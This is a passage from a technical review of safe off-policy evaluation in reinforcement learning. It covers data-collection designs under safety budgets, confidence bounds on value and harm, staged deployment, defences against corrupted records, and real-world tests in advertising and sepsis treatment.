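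The algorithm also chooses actions deterministically, always taking the one furthest behind its intended share. This prevents it from going over budget by chance, but leaves no action probabilities for computing importance weights later. If the recorded state omits a relevant variable, such as brake temperature, the averages will be wrong and the data will provide no independent way to correct them.

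### Decision problems in which safety always costs data

Some problems are hard for any method that stays within the budget. *SaVeR* gives an example with one state and three actions. The baseline action has a safety score of 0.5, a second action scores $0.5 + \alpha$, and a third scores 0. The reward variance is 0.001 for each of the first two actions and 0.25 for the unsafe third, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the action that the budget restricts.

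If the target policy chooses all three actions equally often, the best design without the constraint takes the unsafe action 89% of the time. (The paper's proof gives 99% because it treats the variances as standard deviations.) With the constraint at $\alpha = 0.25$, the average score must be at least 0.375, so at most half of the data can come from the unsafe action. The best allocation then takes the unsafe action about 48% of the time and needs about 70% more data than the unconstrained design for the same accuracy.

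The paper calls such problems intractable, although the safe estimate still converges to the right answer. Its extra error compared with the unconstrained design remains a fixed proportion of the total error, however large the trial becomes. For a problem to count as tractable, the paper requires the extra error to shrink faster than the total, in proportion to $n^{-3/2}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded decisions.

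To say when this is possible, it asks how many baseline episodes would pay for the unsafe ones. Suppose an efficient design needs $m$ episodes of the least safe policy, with score $U_{\min}$, and the baseline fills the rest. The total number of episodes then has to be at least

$$\frac{m}{\alpha}\left(1 - \frac{U_{\min}}{U(\pi_0)}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a worst score of 0, 100 unsafe episodes require a trial of 1,000. The paper goes on to derive a minimum trial size from this, but the last step divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality. Done correctly, the step gives a maximum. If the efficient design needs the unsafe policy in a fixed share $C$ of a very large trial, the budget can pay for it only when

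$$C\left(1 - \frac{U_{\min}}{U(\pi_0)}\right) \le \alpha.$$

So a longer trial does not help when the required share is too high, because the number of unsafe episodes needed grows with the budget. This is a problem when harm is rare and severe, because a strict limit makes $\alpha$ tiny and the dangerous action is the one the hospital most needs to sample.

For tractable problems, the paper proves that the algorithm's mean squared error exceeds that of a reference method by an amount of order $n^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithms. The reference method obeys the same budget but knows the reward variances in advance. For target policies that choose uniformly at random, a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate. The difference reflects the error added by having to learn the variances. It excludes the error added by the safety limit, which also affects the reference method.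 The bound on total error includes that effect through a term that grows with the square of $1/\alpha$, so a limit ten times as strict can make that term 100 times as large.

The theorem also requires a great deal of data. Up to constants and logarithms, $n$ must exceed $(LSA^2)^2$, where $L$ is the number of decisions in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. If every history on the ten-junction route counts as its own state, there are 1,023 states, and the condition requires about 1.7 billion decisions. Collecting them at fifty runs a day would take about 9,000 years. The analysis also assumes that the analyst knows how actions lead from one state to the next, so it does not cover dangers that come from unexpected transitions.

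The algorithm did well in simulations with far less data. The tests were a single decision with 11 actions, another with 30 actions built from film ratings, a tree with 15 states, and a small grid in which the agent's moves were partly random. The main comparison was with a simple rule that runs the target policy whenever the budget is positive and the baseline otherwise. All the methods satisfied the constraint, and *SaVeR* had a lower error than the simple rule in all four tests, even on the grid, where routes merge and the theory does not apply. The simple rule ran the baseline more often than necessary. In the two single-decision tests, *SaVeR* also beat the design by Wan and colleagues. Part of that advantage may come from the estimator, since their design uses importance weights and a policy fixed in advance. None of the tests involved a rare catastrophe.

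### Minimising variance under a cost limit

In their method SCOPE, Chen and colleagues keep per-decision importance weights and look for the data-collection policy that gives them the lowest variance within a limit on cost. SCOPE starts at the last decision and works backwards, solving a small problem for each state. Minimising the variance of the whole estimate with one limit on the expected cost of an episode is hard to do directly, because a choice at the first decision affects both the variance and the cost of everything after it.

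Write $\tilde r_t(s,a)$ for the mean square of the weighted reward still to come, counted from action $a$ at time $t$. At the last decision this is $r(s,a)^2$. Before that,

$$\tilde r_t(s,a) = 2\,q_{\pi,t}(s,a)\,r(s,a) - r(s,a)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{b_{t+1}(a' \mid s')}\,\tilde r_{t+1}(s',a')\right].$$

The last term contains the ratios of the policy already chosen for the next step, so an action looks costly if it leads to states where the weights will be large. The policy for time $t$ then minimises

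$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^2}{b_t(a \mid s)}\,\tilde r_t(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a b_t(a \mid s)\,q^c_{b,t}(s,a) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,v^c_{\pi,t}(s).$$

The left side of the limit is the expected cost of data collection from this state to the end. The right side is the target policy's expected cost from the same state, with $\varepsilon$ now the tolerated excess. Because the later steps are already settled, each problem has the same form as for a single decision, and standard software can solve it. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, that its variance is no higher than when running the target policy, and that data collection has at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the target policy's expected cost.

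As with a single decision, these guarantees hold because the target policy always satisfies the limit, so the limit gives little protection when the target policy may be unsafe. On the hospital's route with $\varepsilon = 0$, SCOPE again returns the target policy, which falls in about 5% of episodes. With a fixed limit a tenth as high, the ramp probability would be 0.05 at each junction, the mean squared weight would be 16 million again, and the guarantee about variance would no longer hold.

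SCOPE also needs the target policy's expected rewards and costs before the trial. Chen and colleagues estimate them from old data with fitted Q evaluation, but this doesn't help evaluate the ramp if the old data come only from a baseline that avoids it. When old data are too scarce, they recommend running the target policy as a "safe backup". That makes sense if the aim is to be no more dangerous than an ordinary test, but not if the hospital is trying to avoid that test.

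Earlier designs had no limit. As Chen and colleagues describe them, Hanna and others (2017) adjusted the data-collection policy by gradient descent on the variance, and Liu and Zhang (2024) calculated a low-variance policy from logged data. The next table compares SCOPE, with $\varepsilon = 0$, and Liu and Zhang's method on five simulated robots. The variance and cost columns are scaled so that running the target policy equals 1. The last two columns give the total cost of matching the accuracy that the target policy reaches at a cost of 1,000.

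| Robot | Variance, SCOPE | Variance, Liu and Zhang | Cost per episode, SCOPE | Cost per episode, Liu and Zhang | Total cost, SCOPE | Total cost, Liu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 1.397 | 746 | 1,136 |
| Hopper | 0.596 | 0.542 | 0.930 | 1.523 | 552 | 824 |
| Double pendulum | 0.778 | 0.724 | 0.876 | 1.399 | 681 | 1,014 |
| Pendulum | 0.439 | 0.351 | 0.961 | 1.743 | 425 | 615 |
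| Walker | 0.728 | 0.696 | 0.953 | 1.485 | 694 | 1,031 |

The unconstrained design, which ignores cost, has slightly lower variance but a much higher cost per episode. On three of the five robots, its total cost was higher than that of running the target policy. SCOPE reduced the total cost by 25% to 57.5%, and by about half on two simulated grids with 1,000 and 27,000 states.

On the robots, however, the average cost of an episode was only 4% to 12% lower with SCOPE than with the target policy, and most of the reduction in total cost came from needing fewer episodes. Running fewer episodes helps when harm accumulates gradually. It helps less when a single episode could be a disaster, because each one remains nearly as dangerous as a direct test of the target policy. The costs in these experiments were also mild and frequent. On the robots they measured how forcefully the motors acted, and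 on the grids they were random numbers. The old data came from 30 policies that ranged from untrained to well trained, so the method could learn about costs that would never have appeared in data from a cautious baseline.

### Designs based on a faulty simulator

If old data are scarce, engineers can design the data-collection policy in a simulator. But a policy that gives low-variance estimates in the simulator may give high-variance ones in reality if actions have different effects there. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, address this by designing the policy for the worst case within a user-specified range of plausible transition probabilities. An inner loop searches that range for the probabilities that maximize the estimate's variance, and an outer loop adjusts the policy to reduce it. An optional penalty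 keeps the probabilities from moving too far from those in the original simulator.

They prove that, for a simple class of policies, the worst-case variance approaches the lowest achievable value as the number of adjustments grows. But the bound on the remaining gap contains $C^{2T}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio at a single decision. For the switch that chooses at every junction, $C$ is 20, so over ten junctions this factor is about $10^{26}$. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only when episodes are short or the two policies are similar.

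The experiments used randomly generated decision problems and a shop that orders stock under uncertain demand. Under the transitions that were worst for each method, the robust design's variance rose the least. Variance rose more with two earlier designs meant to reduce it, including the one by Hanna and others, than with the target policy itself. Errors in a simulator can therefore harm a design tuned closely to it more than a design with no tuning.

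In this paper "robust" refers only to the accuracy of the estimate. The method minimises variance without limiting cost, so it can choose dangerous actions more often than the target policy would. For a safe trial, the worst-case search would also have to cover harm, by keeping the expected cost under a fixed limit for every plausible set of transitions. If the real ramp might have half the simulated grip, the trial would have to allow few enough crossings to stay under the limit at that grip. The paper's proofs do not cover this version, and a wider range of plausible transitions would allow fewer ramp crossings from which to estimate the risk.

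## When is the evidence strong enough to run the new policy?

After the trial, the hospital has to decide whether the robot may follow the target policy. A single estimate of the policy's performance isn't enough to decide this, because another data set of the same size might have led to a very different estimate. The usual approach is to subtract a margin for error from the estimate and run the policy only if the result is good enough.

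Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe how to do this with importance weights. The analyst picks an error probability $\delta$, such as 0.05, and computes a lower limit $L$ from the data such that

$$P\big(V(\pi) \ge L\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The policy's value is fixed, so the 95% probability applies to the data sets the trial might have produced. The method sets the limit $L$ too high for at most 5% of those data sets, and $L$ alone doesn't show whether the actual data set is one of them. Thomas warns that if $L$ comes out at 0.8, it is wrong to say that the value is at least 0.8 with probability 95%.

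### A lower limit on value

Each episode gives a weighted return $Z_i = w_i G_i$, and the average $\bar Z$ estimates the target policy's value. Hoeffding's inequality provides the simplest margin. It uses only the number of episodes and the largest weighted return that could ever occur, $B$:

$$L = \bar Z - B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The *empirical Bernstein* inequality also uses the sample variance $S^2$ of the weighted returns:

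$$L = \bar Z - \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here $B$ is divided by roughly $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so its effect shrinks faster as data accumulate. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* instead uses a margin derived from Cantelli's inequality, which requires a finite mean squared weight but no upper bound on the weights. For returns of size at most $M$, the margin is $M\sqrt{(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]/(\delta n)}$. Student's t-test subtracts about $1.645\,S/\sqrt n$ when $\delta$ is 0.05. This is correct only if the average is normally distributed, which becomes a reasonable assumption with enough episodes.

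At the hospital's single junction, the data-collection policy takes the ramp 5% of the time, the baseline earns 1 point, and the target policy's true value is 1.49. The table gives the 95% lower limit for typical data.

| Method | What it needs | 1,000 episodes | 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest weighted return (20) | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| Cantelli | Mean squared weight (5.26) | 0.86 | 1.35 |
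| Empirical Bernstein | Largest weighted return and sample variance | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Student's t | Sample variance and a normal average | 1.27 | 1.44 |

With 1,000 episodes, only the t-test shows that the target policy earns more than the baseline. With 20,000, every method does.

A better estimator can help too. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* points out that the standard inequalities also apply to doubly robust estimates. With a perfect model, the empirical Bernstein limit from 1,000 episodes rises from 0.95 to 1.28. Hoeffding's limit stays at 0.72 because it doesn't depend on the variance.

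On the ten-junction route, $B$ is 200 billion points, the value for an episode with ten ramp crossings, so Hoeffding's margin is 1.7 billion points even with 20,000 episodes. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by replacing every weighted return above a cap $c$ with $c$, then using the empirical Bernstein inequality with $c$ in place of $B$. Capping never raises the estimate of reward, so the lower limit remains valid. The cap must be low enough to keep the margin narrow without removing too much of the average. They choose it using a separate twentieth of the data, because the proof requires a cap that does not depend on the episodes it is applied to.

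One experiment tested this on 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower limit of −5,831,000, empirical Bernstein gave −129,703, and the capped version gave 0.154. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

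Another test used a simulator of online advertising, built from a large company's records. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. Two million episodes from the old policy gave a lower limit of 0.077 for the new one, just enough to favour it, and five million gave 0.0803. That is a lot of data for a modest improvement, though the company's website had several hundred thousand visitors a day. A hospital robot with fifty runs a day would need more than a century to collect two million episodes.

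In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) built a lower limit for single decisions that uses self-normalised weights and allows for their bias. They report that it gave tighter intervals than its main competitors.

### How often the limits are wrong

The inequalities hold for any distribution that meets their stated conditions, so they give conservative bounds. The *bootstrap* is less conservative. It draws thousands of new data sets from the recorded episodes, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate the error. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, uses a version that also corrects for bias and skew.

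One comparison of the methods used artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and a known true mean. Each method computed 95% lower limits on the mean from samples of 20 to 2,000, with each case repeated 100,000 times. The capped inequality never gave a limit above the true mean, so its limits could have been higher and still met the 95% guarantee. The t-test's error rate was low in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), bootstrapping weighted returns can require only a tenth as much data as the inequalities do.

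The t-test is convenient, but it has to estimate the variance from the same weighted data, which adds further uncertainty, as *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* notes.

Thomas found that combining the bootstrap with self-normalised weights gave the tightest limits in his tests, but with few episodes and a target policy worse than the data-collection policy, the limits were too high much more than 5% of the time. This happens because self-normalised weights bias the estimate towards the data-collection policy's value. Thomas considers the bias tolerable for testing whether a new policy beats the old one, because a limit near the old policy's value will seldom suggest an improvement. But the hospital can't tolerate it when checking for harm, because it has to know whether falls are below a fixed level.

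### Harm needs an upper limit

A high value does not rule out falls, so the hospital needs a separate upper limit on harm. Methods that are cautious in one direction can be reckless in the other. Suppose it runs 2,000 episodes at the single junction. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes a fall. The weighted falls are then all zero, so both the t-test and the bootstrap put the 95% upper limit at exactly zero. The true rate is 0.005, so this supposed 95% limit fails at least 37% of the time. (The zero-event certificate would give 0.015.)

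Thomas suggests flipping the returns before weighting them. For falls, this means counting the episodes without one. The average of $w_i(1-X_i)$, where $X_i$ is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, estimates $1-p$, and a lower limit $L'$ on it gives

$$p \le 1 - L'.$$

Capping now errs on the safe side, because it lowers the estimated chance of a safe episode and so raises the limit on harm. Missing coverage has the same effect. If the baseline always takes the corridor, each of its episodes counts as half a safe episode, so the limit on the chance of a fall is at least 0.5.

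The flipped limit can be very loose, since it includes the noise from all the safe episodes. With 20,000 episodes and ten falls, the empirical Bernstein version gives 0.049, almost ten times the true rate. If the engineers know that no fall can have a weight above 10, they can apply the inequality directly to the weighted falls and get 0.014. An exact calculation from the count of ten falls gives 0.0085. On the ten-junction route, the earlier data set of 1,000 episodes had an average weight of 0.17, so its flipped limit is at least 0.83. The hospital can't run the policy with a limit that high, but the limit correctly reflects how little information those data contain about the policy.

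The hospital can require a policy to pass several limits at once, such as one for value, one for expected cost and one for falls, without making $\delta$ smaller. An unacceptable policy breaks at least one requirement, and it can pass only if the limit for that requirement is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

### Learn on one part of the data, test on another

So far the target policy has been fixed in advance. Often the analyst wants to use the data to find a good policy as well as to test it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* sets out a procedure for this:

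1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower limit from the test set alone.
4. Run the candidate if the limit is high enough, and otherwise keep the baseline.

Any learning method can propose the candidate, because the guarantee comes entirely from the third step. Thomas and colleagues use the training data to predict each policy's limit on the larger test set, and among the policies they expect to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated value. When data are scarce, this tends to select policies that only looked good in the training set by chance. They therefore consider only mixtures of the baseline and a new policy, and use cross-validation to decide how far from the baseline to go. In mountain car, they found an improvement using the capped inequality with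 900 episodes, or with 400 when they restricted the search this way. With 50 episodes, they always kept the original policy.

Testing many candidates on the same data breaks the guarantee. If two unacceptable policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With twenty such policies and independent tests, it is 64%, and a computer search may consider thousands of policies. The hospital could restore the guarantee by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates, this makes Hoeffding's margin about 1.8 times as wide, so the same precision takes 3.3 times the data. Setting aside a test set and using it on only one candidate usually requires less data.

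A correct procedure limits how often it returns a bad policy, but most of the policies it does return can still be bad. Thomas gives the example of an algorithm that returns no policy 95% of the time and a bad one otherwise. It meets the definition of a safe algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$, but every policy it returns is bad. A more realistic procedure can also approve mostly bad policies when good candidates are rare. Suppose engineers test 100 policies, each on fresh data, and only two are acceptable. If the acceptable ones pass 80% of the time and the others 5% of the time, we would expect 1.6 good policies and 4.9 bad ones to pass, so about three out of four approved policies would be unacceptable.

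A smaller $\delta$ helps and requires only moderately more data. With Hoeffding's inequality, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% takes about 2.3 times as much data for the same margin. The t-test and the bootstrap are less suitable for such small probabilities because they depend on the far tail of a distribution, where there is little data.

### Checking while the data arrive

A trial can last for months, and the staff will want to look at the results before it ends. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for these early looks. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that collects more data because a new policy looks promising but the confidence interval is inconclusive. The final sample size then depends on the earlier results, which invalidates the interval. For normally distributed data, looking ten times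 at a test with a 5% error rate raises the error rate to about 19%.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $[L_t, U_t]$ that are all correct together with the chosen probability:

$$P\big(L_t \le V(\pi) \le U_t \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The hospital can look after every episode and stop whenever it likes. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, explain the construction as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the true average is $v$. After $t$ episodes, the sceptic's wealth is

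$$K_t(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i(w_iX_i - v)\big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before episode $i$. If the claim is true, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. The analyst can therefore reject any $v$ against which the sceptic has multiplied the money twentyfold, with a 5% chance of error over the whole trial. Karampatziakis and colleagues add a second bet that exploits the fact that the weights must average 1.

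Suppose the hospital wants to show that the target policy's chance of a fall at the single junction is below 0.01, and the true chance is 0.005. The sceptic bets that falls will be rarer than claimed, so $\lambda_i$ is negative. With the largest permitted bet, each episode without a fall increases the wealth by about 0.1%, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 3,000 such episodes in a row, the same number as in the zero-event certificate. But a single fall would reduce the wealth to zero, and it would stay there. With half that bet, a fall only halves the wealth, which would then typically reach 20 after about 19,500 episodes, including about ten falls.

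Karampatziakis and colleagues use their sequences for *gated deployment*. The current policy stays in use and collects data, and the new one replaces it only when the data rule out that the current one is better. The hospital could also use the limits to abandon the target policy as soon as the lower limit on falls under it exceeds the acceptable level.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method to data-collection policies that change during the trial, and to weights with no known maximum. In their example, a clinical trial gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but gives it to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are about 5, while the largest is 1,000. Limits based on the largest weight would be needlessly wide for the whole trial, so theirs depend on the observed variance. Their results are for single decisions, but a whole episode can be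 treated as one decision if it has a single weight and episodes don't affect each other.

### Widening in stages

A large step from the baseline to the target policy produces extreme weights. Several small steps avoid them, if each accepted policy is run to collect the data for testing the next one. On the ten-junction route, raising the ramp probability from 5% to 50% in one step gives a mean squared weight of 16 million. Raising it to 12%, 23%, 37% and then 50% keeps the mean squared weight below 3 at every step.

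With 1,000 episodes under each of the first four policies and a 1% risk per crossing, we would still expect about 76 falls, compared with 49 in 1,000 episodes of the target policy. But the hospital can stop early. It would also notice overheating brakes sooner, since the robot makes more crossings per run at each stage. With overheating brakes, the fall rate would rise from about one in 4,400 episodes at the first stage to one in 770 at the second, well before the robot takes the ramp half the time.

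*High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes a version of this called Daedalus. Daedalus keeps a list of the policies that have passed, runs the one with the best estimated value, and adds the new episodes to its training and test sets. After accepting a policy, it discards the old test data, because those data helped determine what it ran next. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that keeps the data, which makes the test sets larger but gives up part of the proof. In mountain car with 200 episodes, the variant reached an average return of 0.7 to 0.86 with the t-test and the bootstrap, compared with about 0.6 for a single improvement from the same amount of data. The allowed rate of accepting a policy worse than the original was 5%, and the variant did so in fewer than 0.6% of cases in mountain car and never in the other two simulations.

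*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), by Jagerman and colleagues, introduces the Safe Exploration Algorithm for single decisions. The algorithm keeps learning a new policy from the deployed policy's data, and switches to it when the lower confidence limit on its reward is above the upper limit on the deployed policy's reward. Each limit can be wrong with probability $\delta$, so both hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% with the paper's setting of 0.05. In many repeated experiments, the algorithm never switched to a worse policy. However, the proof accounts for only two possible errors, so its guarantee covers a single comparison but not a long series of them.

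In 2018, Cohen, Yu and Wright proposed another variation, diverse exploration, which runs several different policies that have all passed the test rather than only the best one. For the hospital, these could be policies that take the ramp at different junctions. Each would make few crossings per run, but together they would provide data on every ramp.

Small error probabilities add up over many tests. With $k$ tests, the chance of accepting at least one unacceptable policy can be as large as $k\delta$. (*High Confidence Policy Improvement* gives $2\delta$ for any number of rounds, which Thomas's dissertation corrects.) If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error passes 50% at the 14th test. At that error rate, a hospital that tested an unacceptable policy every week would have a 93% chance of approving at least one within a year.

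The hospital can keep the total error probability below 5% for any number of stages by using $\delta_k = 0.05/\big(k(k+1)\big)$ at stage $k$, because these probabilities sum to 0.05. The tenth test then has an error probability of about 0.0005 and, with Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 2.6 times as much data as a test at 5%. The hospital should also compare every new policy with the original requirements, not with its predecessor. If each new policy may be 2% worse than the previous one, ten stages can reduce the value by 18% even if every test is correct.

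### When the environment changes

All these limits apply to the conditions in which the robot collected the data. Suppose the ramp wears down, and the risk of a fall per crossing rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over 20,000 episodes. The average risk is 1%, so the estimate for the target policy at the single junction is 0.005 falls per episode. If the wear continues at the same pace, the real rate over the next 20,000 episodes will be 0.01 falls per episode.

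The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues remain valid when conditions drift, but they then cover the policy's average value so far. They also assume that the drift does not depend on the robot's own actions. If ramp crossings cause the wear, the target policy will wear the ramp down faster than the data-collection policy did, and the data will not reflect this faster wear.

In 2020, Chandak and colleagues proposed forecasting the policy's future value instead. Their method computes an importance-weighted estimate for each past episode, fits a smooth trend to these estimates over time and extends it to the period when the new policy would run. To measure the uncertainty, it uses a *wild bootstrap*, which randomly changes the signs of the deviations from the trend and refits the trend. The wild bootstrap allows for noise that differs between episodes, as it does when the data-collection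 policy changes.

This kind of forecast works best for outcomes that every episode helps to measure, such as points. It works less well for falls. The hospital would expect about four in the first half of its data and six in the second, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The hospital also can't use a trend to predict a sudden change, such as someone waxing the ramp.

### When some records are false

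The guarantees also assume the records are accurate. In 2020, Ozisik and Thomas studied an attacker who corrupts data to get a bad policy approved, and found that tests of this kind are highly sensitive to even a few corrupted data points.

The reason is that one record can have an enormous weight. On the ten-junction route, a false record of an episode with ten ramp crossings and a return of 20 points has a weight of 10 billion. That record alone raises the plain average of 20,000 episodes by ten million points. With self-normalised weights, the estimate becomes almost exactly 20, the return of the false episode.

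Confidence limits offer little protection against false records. The empirical Bernstein margin is so wide here that one false record can't overcome it, but 22 of them, only 0.1% of the data, would raise the lower limit from far below zero to about 6.5 million points. A limit that high would expose the fraud, but a careful attacker could adjust the false returns until the limit looked believable. An honest error in the logged probabilities can do similar damage.

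Capping limits the influence of each record. If the cap on weighted returns is 100, one false record can raise the average of 20,000 episodes by at most 0.005 points, and 22 false records can raise it by at most 0.11. Ozisik and Thomas's more robust algorithm applies this idea by capping the importance weights at a level that depends on how many corrupted records the user wants to withstand. They demonstrated it on a small grid and in a simulation of diabetes treatment. A lower cap gives more protection but makes the test more conservative, so good policies need more data to pass.

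For harm, the cap has to be applied to the flipped returns, where it limits how far false reports of safe episodes can lower the upper limit. The cap cannot protect against missing records. If someone deletes the ten falls from the hospital's 20,000 episodes at the single junction, the zero-event certificate puts the chance of a fall below 0.0015, when the true figure is 0.005. The remaining records would look normal, so the hospital could only discover the deletion by comparing the robot's log with an outside source, such as injury reports or repair bills.

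## How well has the method worked in practice?

Off-policy estimates are easiest to check when the new policy later runs anyway, as often happens in online recommendation and advertising. Decision sequences there are short, software logs the probability of each choice, and a bad choice loses a click. In medicine, by contrast, treatment takes many decisions, and nobody logs how likely the doctor was to make each one. Robots can injure people, and a language model may make thousands of decisions in one answer.

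### Recommendation and advertising

Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, compared off-policy estimates with live results from 39 A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations, and each test randomly assigned traffic to the current system or a new one. Each decision was a ranked list of products, logged with its probability. For each test, they used only the current system's data to estimate how the new system would change the number of clicks, then compared this estimate with the change in the live test.

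Although each episode was a single decision, the two systems often overlapped poorly because there were so many possible rankings. In one test, the cap on the weights had to be below about 100 for the variance to be low enough to detect a 1% change, but above $10^{23}$ to guarantee a small enough bias. The comparison excluded uncapped weights because their confidence intervals would have been too wide to favour either system. A doubly robust estimator would not have helped much, because clicks, like falls, are hard to predict and rare, with only about one for every 1,000 adverts.

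The comparison covered four estimators, all with importance weights capped at 100. The simplest only caps the weights. The other three also divide by the total capped weight, calculated over all the data, within groups of similar predicted value, or separately for each situation.

| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
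| Capped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped, then self-normalised over all data | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Same, within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Same, for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Capping alone did badly because it always underestimated the new system's reward, and more of the new systems were better than the old one than were worse. Dividing by the total weight, or self-normalising, corrects for this on average but can still mislead when the new system affects some users more than others. In an example by Gilotte and colleagues, a tenth of customers are registered, and the new system raises their average reward from 10 to 12. Everyone else stays at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the others, the self-normalised estimate is 1.8, which is below the old system's 1.9. Self-normalising within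 each group avoids this error.

Even the best estimator had only a moderate correlation with the live results, and nearly half of the improvements it predicted were not real. Criteo could accept this because a live test would follow. Gilotte and colleagues consider it worse to miss an improvement than to predict a false one, since a false one wastes only the time spent on a live test. For the hospital, predicting a false improvement is worse, because the live test itself could hurt someone.

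More recent work uses importance weights within live tests. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) adds them to an ordinary A/B test and reports much lower squared error when the two policies are similar. When the policies have no useful overlap, its estimators reduce to the ordinary difference between the two groups. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) compares two systems in steps, through a hypothetical system between them, and chooses the wrong one less often than a standard A/B test. Greater precision could shorten a live test and expose fewer people to a bad policy, but some users still have to receive the new policy.

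### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. In intensive care, doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used hospital records to learn a dosing policy called the AI Clinician. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, the policy recommends one of 25 dose combinations, so an episode can have about 18 decisions. The return ranges from −100 to 100, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death.

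The researchers developed the policy on 17,083 admissions to one teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 others. Using self-normalised importance weights, they estimated its median value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. They had picked it from 500 candidate models because it had the highest 95% lower confidence limit on a held-out fifth of the first data set. Picking the best of 500 limits undermines the 95% guarantee, so the separate test on the other hospitals was an important safeguard, but it could not remove errors that affect both data sets.

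The size of the estimated benefit is a reason for caution, because it would be remarkable if adjusting the doses of two existing treatments halved the death rate. If survival counts as 100, death as −100 and there is no discount, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of just under 8%, and a discount would make the implied rate lower. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues write that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed.

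### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described the problems with this kind of evaluation a few months before the AI Clinician paper came out. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal worked on both papers, so the earlier one is a criticism of the general approach, not a reply to the AI Clinician.

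Gottesman and colleagues learned their own sepsis treatment policy from 19,275 patients in the database that Komorowski and colleagues used for development. The policy was deterministic, so a patient had a nonzero weight only if the doctors had followed its recommendation in every four-hour interval. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test set met this condition. If a fifth of patients die, an estimate of the death rate from 25 patients has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

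These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the doctors fewer chances to disagree with the policy. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

None of the estimators solved the problem. Estimates without self-normalisation were wrong by many orders of magnitude. A purely model-based estimate put the learned policy's value at about 70, which would have been possible only if no patient died and stays were less than half as long. The doubly robust estimate suggested the policy was better than the doctors, but it relied on the same optimistic model. This apparent advantage disappeared with self-normalised per-decision weights alone, and the policy that then seemed best was never to treat anyone.

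The policy of never treating patients gets a high estimate because only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors have nonzero weight in it. Doctors withhold these treatments mainly from less ill patients, who usually survive. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) also objects that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would get a misleadingly high estimate, and it does not use statistical off-policy evaluation.

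### Hidden causes of treatment

Doctors choose treatments partly for reasons they don't record. If those reasons also affect survival, they are *hidden confounders*, and importance weights cannot correct for them.

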